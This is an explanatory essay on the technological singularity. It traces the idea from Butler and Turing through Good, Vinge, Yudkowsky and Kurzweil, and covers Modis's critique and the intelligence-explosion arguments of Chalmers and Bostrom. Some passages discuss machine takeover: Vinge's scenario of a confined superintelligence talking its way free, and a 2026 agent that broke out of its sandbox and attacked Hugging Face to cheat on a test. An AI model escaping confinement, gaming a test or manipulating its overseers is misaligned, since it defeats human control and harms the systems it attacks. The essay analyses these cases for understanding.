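# The Technological Singularity and How It Differs from Stories of Machine Takeover

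## What the Singularity claim is, and the fears it is confused with

The technological singularity, often just "the Singularity", is a hypothesised break in human history. Technological progress would keep speeding up until machines, or people with technologically enhanced minds, far surpassed the best human thinkers. These new minds would then drive progress themselves, and life would change so much that nobody living before the break could have predicted what came after it. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, and I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later developed most of the idea as it is now understood.

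In 2026 several people in the technology industry announced that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said in an interview reported in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, made the same claim in a speech at the International Monetary Fund (Clark, 2026). The payments company Stripe (2026) told its investors that the singularity had started on 1 January, but it meant only "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start new firms. TechSpot (2026) joked that Stripe was presumably using another definition, since nobody was yet worshipping machine overlords.

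The joke mixes a claim about the pace of progress with a fear about who ends up in charge. People also mix the two when they are being serious. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "escaping the sandbox and losing control of the AI" would be part of the singularity. (A sandbox is a sealed-off environment for testing software.) But people could stay in control while progress sped up enormously, or lose control to machines after progress had stalled.

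### Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the word "singularity", including one that is nearly the opposite of the popular sense, the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), however, Amnon Eden, who had co-edited a volume of debate between advocates and critics of the idea, concluded that all careful accounts of a Singularity by the middle of this century have acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in common.

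Acceleration means that some quantity, such as computing power per dollar, economic output, or the frequency of major innovations, grows at a rising pace. One of Eden's examples is the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. Complex cells appear in November, mammals in the last week of December, and humans late on the final evening. The milestones cluster towards the end, though surely in part because people know and care more about recent events and so choose more of them as milestones.

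A discontinuity is a turning point after which earlier expectations no longer hold. The usual example is the rise of humans among the apes. A fairly small gain in problem-solving and cooperation produced farms, cities and spacecraft, which nothing in the earlier life of apes would have led an observer to expect. A discontinuity need not be sudden, and Eden includes some accounts in which the change takes a few hours and others in which it takes decades.

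Superintelligence is an intellect, either artificial or an enhanced human one, that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. A system that outdid the best mathematicians, surgeons and diplomats at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess. Eden adds that ordinary measures such as IQ scores would be meaningless for such a mind.

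Stripe's version has acceleration and perhaps a turning point, but no superintelligence, so by Eden's definition it describes a boom, not a Singularity. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson is a critic of the Singularity who nonetheless accepts both acceleration and the coming of superintelligence. He denies the discontinuity, on the ground that this step would matter no more on a cosmic scale than earlier rises in complexity. By contrast, Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, defines the Singularity simply as a period of greatly accelerated technological advance that changes the human condition within a lifetime.

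The marks can also conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted writers on the subject into three schools, which stress accelerating change, the unpredictability of the future, and the feedback by which intelligence improves itself. The three claims support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. If technology follows curves so smooth that a forecaster can date inventions decades ahead, the future beyond superintelligence is not unpredictable. And if smarter minds speed up research, forecasts that extend today's curves will be wrong. Evidence for "the Singularity" may therefore support one version and count against another.

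### Two routes to superintelligence

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four ways technology might produce minds greater than human ones. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Connections between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the brain. Later writers usually reduce these to two routes, artificial intelligence (AI) and intelligence amplification (IA), which raises human intelligence through computers, networks, brain interfaces or biology.

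Vinge gave everyday examples of intelligence amplification. He suggested that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and that chess tournaments might admit teams of one human and one computer. He thought amplification would be much easier than building a mind from nothing. So far he has not been proved right, and the announcements of 2026 rest mainly on what AI systems can do.

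Eden observes that writers tend to describe the AI route as a catastrophe and the amplification route as a deliverance from disease and ageing, and blames much of the public confusion on the use of one word for both. The observation about writers seems right, but either route could turn out well or badly. Altman expects superintelligent AI to be "hugely positive", and a small class of enhanced people might mistreat everyone else. The routes differ in where the intelligence comes from, and even that line is not always sharp, since a programmer who directs a team of AI agents could be an example of either.

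### The black hole and the infinite curve

The name is a metaphor from physics. A black hole is a region from which nothing, not even light, can escape, and its boundary is called the event horizon. Inside is typically a singularity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes as a breakdown in spacetime. An outside observer cannot see what happens beyond the horizon. In the same way, the argument goes, people living before superintelligence cannot see what much smarter minds will do. Vinge wrote of science-fiction authors who felt "an opaque wall across the future".

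Strictly speaking, the metaphor is named after the wrong part of the black hole, since the event horizon is the part that blocks the view. (Clark called the speech to the IMF "Inside the Event Horizon".) The comparison is also too strong, because a real horizon hides everything behind it, while a stronger mind is unpredictable only in some ways. A beginner playing a chess computer can predict that it will win, though not which moves it will make.

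In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. Suppose a population takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The intervals add up to twenty years, so on paper the population becomes infinite after twenty years. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, because each doubling takes as long as the last.

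In 1960, the famous paper *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted a curve of this sort to two thousand years of human population growth and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time reported that Heinz von Foerster did not really believe people would fill the universe and used the equation partly to get attention. The real population left the curve around 2000, according to data plotted in *End of the world in 2026?*, and the predicted day recently passed without incident.

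Some critics dismiss the technological Singularity because nothing physical can become infinite. Sandberg regards this as a misunderstanding, because hardly anyone who uses the term believes in infinite progress. A curve that heads for infinity may still describe growth well for a long time. The infinity marks where the equation stops applying and something else has to happen, though the equation can't be used to predict what. In von Foerster's case, growth slowed. The confusion is understandable, since physicists also often find a quantity growing without limit near the singularity in a black hole.

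### One turn of the self-improvement loop

Most accounts rely on recursive self-improvement to get from fast progress to superintelligence. In this loop, AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. The process would more realistically be indirect, with people taking part at several points, though the phrase suggests a program that rewrites itself overnight.

For example, a laboratory may want to improve on its trained model, the program at the core of an AI system. Its researchers suspect that feeding in the training data in a different order would help. The current model writes the code to test the idea, launches a batch of small training runs, fixes the ones that crash, and compares the results with those of the old method. The new order helps a little. The model tests dozens of other changes in the same way, and most fail. The researchers put the few successes into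 the plan for one very large training run, for which the model may also write practice problems and grade the answers. The run takes weeks or months. The laboratory then tests the new model and, if it does well, uses it for the work the old model did, which completes one turn of the cycle.

What happens next depends on how good the successor is at research. It may find larger improvements, or find them sooner, which shortens the generation time (the time one turn of the loop takes). If this continues, the result is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid and accelerating growth in machine intelligence. But the easy improvements may run out faster than the models get better at finding new ones, in which case the loop continues but yields less each time. A laboratory can therefore have a working loop without an explosion, and much of the dispute over the Singularity is about whether to expect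 one.

Clark told the IMF that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. This is good evidence that writing code, one step in the loop, has become much faster, but weaker evidence that the whole loop has. Some of the additional code may be of little use, and writing code faster does not shorten the computing time needed for the experiments and the large training run.

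Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because each cycle only requires training a new model, and AI will probably take it over first. The production loop has the longest, because it requires building factories. Software improvements alone might be enough for an explosion, and if they aren't, adding better chip designs might be. The amplification route also has a loop, in which people with brain–computer interfaces design the next generation of interfaces, as Yudkowsky suggested. Its cycles would presumably be slow, because each one would require surgery.

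### Takeover, uprising, apocalypse and technophobia

That loop does not require a machine to hate anyone. Even so, talk of the Singularity brings up at least four other ideas, which people tend to treat as a single fear.

A machine takeover is a possible event in which humans lose control of society to machines. It would count as a takeover whether the machines were malevolent or indifferent, and it would not require violence. Banks, ministries and armies might bring one about by handing one decision after another to AI systems, because the systems decide faster and better, until nobody could take the decisions back.

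A robot-uprising story, by contrast, has a plot in which machines turn hostile and attack or enslave humanity, as Skynet's killer robots do in *The Terminator*. Someone can love these films or find their plots absurd regardless of how likely they think a real takeover is.

Apocalyptic narratives form a much wider class, in which the present world ends soon and a radically different one replaces it, for better or worse. The Book of Revelation, which ends happily for the faithful, and a forecast that enhanced humans will abolish disease and death by 2045 both fit this pattern without a hostile machine. A film in which the heroes switch off one murderous computer and go home is not apocalyptic. Yudkowsky used the label "Apocalyptism" for what casual readers take away from garbled reports of the Singularity, the idea that some crazy nerds believe an unspecified huge thing is about to happen.

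Technophobia is a fear or rejection of a technology that goes beyond the evidence of its dangers. Nobody can tell whether a worried person is technophobic without first finding out how dangerous the technology is, so calling someone technophobic cannot settle an argument about the danger. People still use the word, or the related word "luddite", as if it could. Eden recalls that an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". This is an odd description of Musk, who helped to found OpenAI.

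The Singularity is connected to one of these ideas, machine takeover. A superintelligent machine would be far more capable of a takeover than any existing system, and Vinge's essay describes the change as a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Readers therefore have reason to associate the two. But the Singularity is distinct from a danger it might bring, and the evidence for each is different.

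To assess the growth claim, researchers need to measure how much AI speeds up research, how long each generation of AI models takes to develop, and whether new advances are getting harder to find. Mathematical models help show which of these measurements matter most. The likelihood of a takeover depends more on how AI systems behave when their goals conflict with their instructions, and on whether people can still stop them. Historians of religion and film can explain where the takeover stories come from, and surveys can show who is afraid and of what, but neither can show that the growth claim is false, because a forecast that resembles a prophecy may still come true.

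A single incident can look like evidence for several different claims. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attempt to cheat on a test. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post that mentioned the attack among other recent advances. The attack is direct but mixed evidence about whether people can control AI, since the agent escaped its sandbox but OpenAI was able to shut the models down. It also shows that the models had become skilled at breaking into computers, but not that each generation of AI is arriving faster than the last.

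## The founding texts from Turing to Kurzweil

The fear that machines will end up in charge is about a century older than the argument for an intelligence explosion. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper. The letter described machinery as a form of life that was evolving faster than animals. Nicholas Carr, who reprinted it on the blog Rough Type, thought it resembled modern predictions of servitude to AI. Butler expanded the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has abolished its machines. According to Sci Phi Journal, the narrator risks trial for reintroducing machinery because he owns a watch, and three chapters retell "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that explains the ban.

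In the treatise, people keep choosing the more useful machine, come to depend on it, and end up spending their lives feeding and repairing it. The machines neither design one another nor rise up. It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant the treatise, since much of the novel mocks people who follow an argument wherever it leads.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) ends his radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* with an idea borrowed from Butler. Most of the talk describes how to educate a machine. A schoolmaster who doesn't know how the machine works inside teaches it through a typewriter keyboard, with one key for pleasure and another for pain, and the machine keeps indexes of its past choices and their results. At a very late stage it might investigate its own rules for choosing, which is the closest the talk comes to self-improvement. Turing then supposes that such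 machines exist. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concludes that we should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler described.

Turing gives no date and no argument for the last step. Plenty of clever people take orders from less clever ones, so greater intelligence alone does not establish who will rule. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning Turing gave in 1951. Even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power "at strategic moments", Turing thought we should feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

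### Von Neumann's essential singularity

The word "singularity" comes from an obituary, Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These changes seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In that sentence, Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines, give a date or say whether the change would be welcome. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science and turn to "entirely different things". The break von Neumann had in mind may have been partly a change in what people care about.

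"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. The function 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, but near an essential singularity, a function of complex numbers comes as close as you like to every possible value. On the next page, Ulam says that von Neumann forecast events by "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function beyond the region where it is known. This method cannot give a value at an essential singularity. Von Neumann may therefore have meant that prediction would fail, not that progress would become infinite, though this may read too much into a casual remark.

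Later writers read their own theories into the sentence. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) puts it in quotation marks as von Neumann's own words, omits its reference to changes in how people live, and takes it to mean that progress is exponential, although many accelerating curves are not. Vinge was more careful, noting that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect.

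### Good and the docile machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science, and nobody would need to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

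His better-known paper of 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turns this into a short argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later developed the argument at much greater length.

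The proviso is odd because people are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which only works if it is already cooperative. Good nevertheless stated that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, as quoted on the site organism.earth. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

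Kurzweil quotes Good's passage at length but ends the sentence with a full stop just before the proviso, which makes the last invention look like an unconditional promise. Vinge keeps the proviso but complains that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences, since an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. That complaint is a little unfair, because Good had raised the possibility of extermination in 1959.

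### Vinge's forecast

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its present name, the singularity, in a short piece for the magazine Omni in January 1983. According to History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, which misdates the piece to 1993, he used the word for the creation of the first "ultraintelligent machine", Good's term. By his 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he had widened it to any greater-than-human intelligence, whether from computers, networks, brain–computer interfaces or biology.

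Vinge's forecast depended mostly on hardware. The first three routes needed better computers, and computers had improved steadily for decades. A later reprint of his essay adds that the biological route also needs them, indirectly. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so he gave specific dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not yet ended, and the announcements of 2026 fall within it.

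Vinge also described what would happen if the Singularity never came. At a workshop in 1992, most participants estimated that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. In that case, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful computers that never "woke up", and although the period would probably seem like a golden age, progress would end.

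If the change did come, he expected it to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which has to test changes on real bodies, while people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He did not calculate how long this would take, and spoke loosely of what might happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening. The weak point in this argument is that many questions in medicine and engineering still require physical experiments, such as growing cells, that faster thinking would not speed up.

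Vinge thought a ban would fail even if every government were in deadly fear of the outcome. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This is compatible with his claim that nobody could use a superhuman machine as a tool, because the argument covers every advance along the way. A country gains little by being first to lose control, but the machines just short of the dangerous one are useful and obedient, and no competitor wants to be the one who stops. Vinge did not consider whether rivals could agree to stop together and check on one another, which would depend on how easily they could hide the work.

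He also did not expect confining the machine to work. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He thought building strict rules into the machine would not help either, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour machines without them.

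Vinge writes that life after the Singularity could be "pretty bad". Human extinction is one possibility, and it may not be the most frightening. Drawing an analogy with the various ways people treat animals, he suggests that larger minds might use human-level minds as components, some of them only for signal processing. He had hoped to find that intelligence amplification was clearly safer, but admits that he did not. One of his reviewers pointed out that it would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge adds that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

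At the end of the essay, Vinge imagines that everything goes well and people become the superhuman minds themselves. They could live as long as they liked, but a mind that never grew would after a few thousand years resemble "a repeating tape loop", and a mind that did grow would eventually have little in common with the person it started as. Minds might also copy parts of themselves and merge with others. Vinge concludes that the new era is too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds that exchange little information. His argument applies to the happy scenario, in which it is unclear who has survived, but the classical frame can still describe extinction well. Vinge still sees a role for human choice, since people are the ones starting the change and have some freedom to choose how it starts.

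### Yudkowsky and recursive self-improvement

In his 1996 online essay *Staring into the Singularity*, the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated how quickly AI could speed up its own improvement. He imagined that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that the researchers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and computing speed reaches infinity after four years. The calculation assumes that a doubling never gets harder and that research needs only thinking time. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, had published a model in 1985 that similarly reached infinity in a finite time.

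Around 2000 Yudkowsky began writing about "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite itself, and writers usually credit him with the phrase "recursive self-improvement". The process is recursive because each improvement makes the system better at finding further improvements. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, may be able to produce a faster version of itself, but the faster version does the same job by the same method, so a second pass gains nothing. By 2005 the phrase was common enough among enthusiasts to appear in an epigraph in Kurzweil's book.

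In 1996 Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity as soon as possible, but in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he argued that designers had to give the first self-improving machine benevolent goals. Good had hoped for a docile machine that would follow instructions, whereas Yudkowsky wanted one whose goals would stay benevolent even after nobody could instruct it. Most later work on the problem follows him in holding that designers must get the machine's goals right.

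### Kurzweil's curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees self-improving machines as a continuation of the historical trend, whereas Good and Yudkowsky see them as a break from it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) presents an idea he developed during the 1990s. He argues that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up exponentially because it uses the products of one stage to make the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more investment, which raises the growth rate itself. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it.

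Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph of how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, based on 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. On the graph's logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but the points curve upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The trend ran through five kinds of machinery, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so it is not specific to silicon chips.

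A small model in Kurzweil's essay relates V, the computing power a fixed sum will buy, to W, the knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, so both grow exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. Kurzweil then lets total spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, so that W grows at a rate proportional to N times V. The percentage growth rate now rises with N, and the solution is a double exponential, a constant raised to a power that itself grows exponentially. The formula printed in the essay is a different, slower curve, whose exponent grows as the square of time. The equation he fits to the data is a true double exponential, so the error doesn't affect the graph.

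This is super-exponential growth, meaning its percentage rate keeps rising, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date, as Kurzweil accepts. His Singularity is the period when the curve is so steep that it looks vertical to ordinary people, so its date is partly a matter of choice. In remarks quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029, and people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with it. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates.

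The second body of evidence is weaker. Kurzweil takes the major events of biology and technology, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, and plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. On logarithmic scales the points fall roughly on a straight line towards the present, and combining fifteen lists from different authors gives much the same result. But this shape is partly built into the method, because an event that happened ten years ago cannot have been followed by a thousand-year gap, so recent events always have short gaps. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats the same kind of series as a hyperbola, which, unlike an exponential, goes to infinity at a finite date. The data may not be good enough to tell the two curves apart.

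Kurzweil expected people to develop the software for machine intelligence mainly by copying the brain. In 2005 he predicted that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how every region of the brain works. They still do not, and developers built the AI of the 2020s by training large networks on text and other data. His forecast of capable machines has therefore been more accurate than his account of how people would build them.

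Kurzweil calls the new epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian", though a few pages later he writes that people will be able to live as long as they want, and scholars of religion have written a good deal about such passages. He adds that the Singularity will also amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations. In the 2001 essay, he writes that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that people will prove wrong to believe they have a hand on the plug. He answers that people will merge with the machines, whose intelligence will still belong to a human civilisation. If "we" includes the machines, we have not lost control to anyone, but this is little comfort to a person who declines to merge. Kurzweil says such people will see the superhuman intelligences as devoted servants, which will need only a trivial part of their powers to look after them. In an invented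 dialogue in the book, a woman from 2004 worries that her machine assistant will just keep her happy and uninformed.

Kurzweil also thinks people can say something useful about life after the Singularity, whereas Vinge saw an opaque wall. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, from the Extropians mailing list in 1998, Hal Finney considers the argument that people can no more understand posthumans than insects can understand people. Kurzweil would reply that people, unlike insects, can reason about things they have never encountered. That seems right, but it supports general statements better than predictions of specific dates.

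### Modis and the S-curve

One of the milestone charts in Kurzweil's book comes from the physicist Theodore Modis, who sorted thirteen lists of events into 28 clusters. Modis draws the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's from such data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that natural growth follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve, with a rate proportional to both the growth already achieved and the growth still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly at first because there are few rabbits, and slowly at the end because there is little grass left. The curve is given by X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, α sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the curve is nearly exponential.

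The exponential curve and the S-curve differ by about 15 per cent once the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, and Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of that size. At that point the ceiling is about seven times the current level. He uses American oil production, transistor counts and world population to estimate that growth starts to look explosive at between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling, which leaves room for at most a fourteenfold increase. An increase of that size in computing would be very useful, but it would hardly be a break in history.

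But the first of these figures is a minimum. If nobody can yet see a bend in the curve, the ceiling is more than about seven times the current level, and it could be a million times that level. To get a maximum, Modis must also assume that nothing can seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size. Computing is a counterexample, because governments and banks already relied on computers in the 1960s, and computing power per dollar has since grown by far more than a factor of ten.

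Kurzweil's law already accounts for S-curves, since each technology follows one until the next takes over. Modis answers that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also flattens. Growth must surely flatten eventually because the universe contains limited matter and energy, and Kurzweil agrees. They disagree about whether it will slow before or after superintelligence, and the curve alone can't settle this because an early S-curve looks too much like an exponential. Modis has a stronger case on individual trends. By a standard statistical test, an S-curve fitted American economic output about three times as well as the exponential Kurzweil had claimed.

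Modis's own forecasts have a mixed record. In 2012 he wrote that the boom in internet use was over for the time being, and that users outside America and the European Union would level off at 33 per cent of the population. He allowed for a new wave after a decade or so, but well over half of the world's people were online by the early 2020s. His forecasts of milestones are harder to judge because they depend heavily on who decides what counts as one. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* pointed out that an exponential trend implied great events in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which had appeared. His S-curve put the next one around 2033. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) used a list of fourteen milestones, counted AI as one that had already arrived, comparable in importance to the internet, and moved the next to 2050–2052. If AI is the event he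 had expected in 2033, it came at least eight years early.

### What the authors took from one another

| Author | Cause of the change | Pace | Welcome? | Do humans keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | People select ever better machines | Gradual | No, according to the treatise | No, they become dependent |
| Turing | Machines that learn, talk and never die | Fast once machines can think | Humbling | Probably not |
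| Von Neumann, in Ulam's account | Accelerating technology | No date | No opinion given | No opinion given |
| Good | Machines design better machines | An explosion, probably before 2000 | Utopia or extermination | Only if the machine is docile |
| Vinge | Any greater-than-human intelligence | Perhaps days or months, starting 2005–2030 | Possibly very bad, possibly beyond good and evil | No |
| Yudkowsky | AI that rewrites itself | Years at most | Yes, given the right goals | No, so its goals must be good |
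| Kurzweil | A law of accelerating evolution | A smooth curve, steepest around 2045 | Mostly | Yes, by merging with machines |

Humans lose control in Butler's treatise because they depend on machines, in Turing's talk because machines outclass them, and in Vinge's essay because people compete with each other. The idea of hostile robots came later, or at least from other sources.

These seven writers also read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the idea than if each had reached it alone. Turing took his conclusion from Butler. Vinge quoted Ulam and Good, and Kurzweil quoted all three. The table of contents of Kurzweil's 2005 book has a heading on protection from "Unfriendly" AI, which is Yudkowsky's term. A close reading can establish what "singularity" meant at each stage and who dropped which condition, but not whether better AI leads to better AI researchers at a rising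 pace. Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine, so he was wrong about the date, but his mechanism remains untested.

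## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the case against it

Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines is nearly true by definition. But Good did not say how much better each new machine would be than its designer, or for how many generations the improvement would continue. The gains could shrink with each generation, so that no intelligence explosion occurs. Most of the philosophical debate since 2010 is about how large the gains would be and how long they would continue.

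### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers set the argument out in steps so that sceptics would have to say which one they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In slightly simplified form, the argument is:

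1. People will build AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he is much more cautious than Vinge or Kurzweil. Each step also depends on the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision to stop.

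The main argument for the first premise is that if the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers also argues that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, deliberate designers should manage it much faster. He later gave this argument less weight because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence might evolve on very few planets. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, so its evolution on Earth is weak evidence that it evolves easily.

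In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes it as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad, the most thorough critic of the case for an intelligence explosion, accepts for the sake of argument the premise that machines may approach human intelligence.

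The second premise requires that people create AI by a method they can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but fails this test because, as Chalmers observes, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation also fails, because a more exact simulation only gives you the same brain. Machine learning, which developers use to build AI today, probably passes, since designers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

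### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the third premise with his proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. So if a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its designer could design.

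The thesis matters because gains compound. The table shows intelligence as a multiple of its starting level if the first gain is 10 per cent.

| Size of each later gain | After 5 generations | After 20 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last (10%, 10%, 10%) | 1.61 | 6.7 | No limit |
| Nine-tenths of the last (10%, 9%, 8.1%) | 1.48 | 2.35 | 2.65 |
| Half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5%) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

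With steady gains, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation. Chalmers suggests that level as a possible threshold for superintelligence. If each gain is half the last, growth nearly stops after five generations. Even with the mild decline in the middle row, intelligence levels off well below three times its starting level. Faster computers would make intelligence approach these limits sooner but would not raise them.

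The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries on his original article, Chalmers points out that the argument stipulates a minimum gain at every step. This is correct, but it leaves open whether real machines would keep achieving that minimum. Chalmers recognizes this, calling proportionality the key issue and saying he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

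He also repeats a parody from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because the pupil still has a human brain, however good the teacher is. An AI designer can also change the equivalent of the pupil's brain, so the parody does not refute Good's argument, but it shows that the argument as worded proves nothing without something like the proportionality thesis.

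Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the thesis. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain would, if anything, lead to a gain of more than 10 per cent at the next step, because fairly small differences between people lead to large differences in what they design. For example, he notes that Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Thorstad supposes that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Turing also had a good deal of help. These objections seem right, but they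 show only that the thesis is unsupported, not that it is false.

### Bostrom's ratio

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom breaks the problem into two quantities. Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, with better effort counting for more. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The speed of progress is then a ratio:

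Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Once AI systems do the design work, optimization power rises with their intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though possibly quite slowly. If recalcitrance falls, so that each doubling of intelligence makes the next unit half as hard to gain, growth becomes hyperbolic. Thorstad reports Bostrom's example, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

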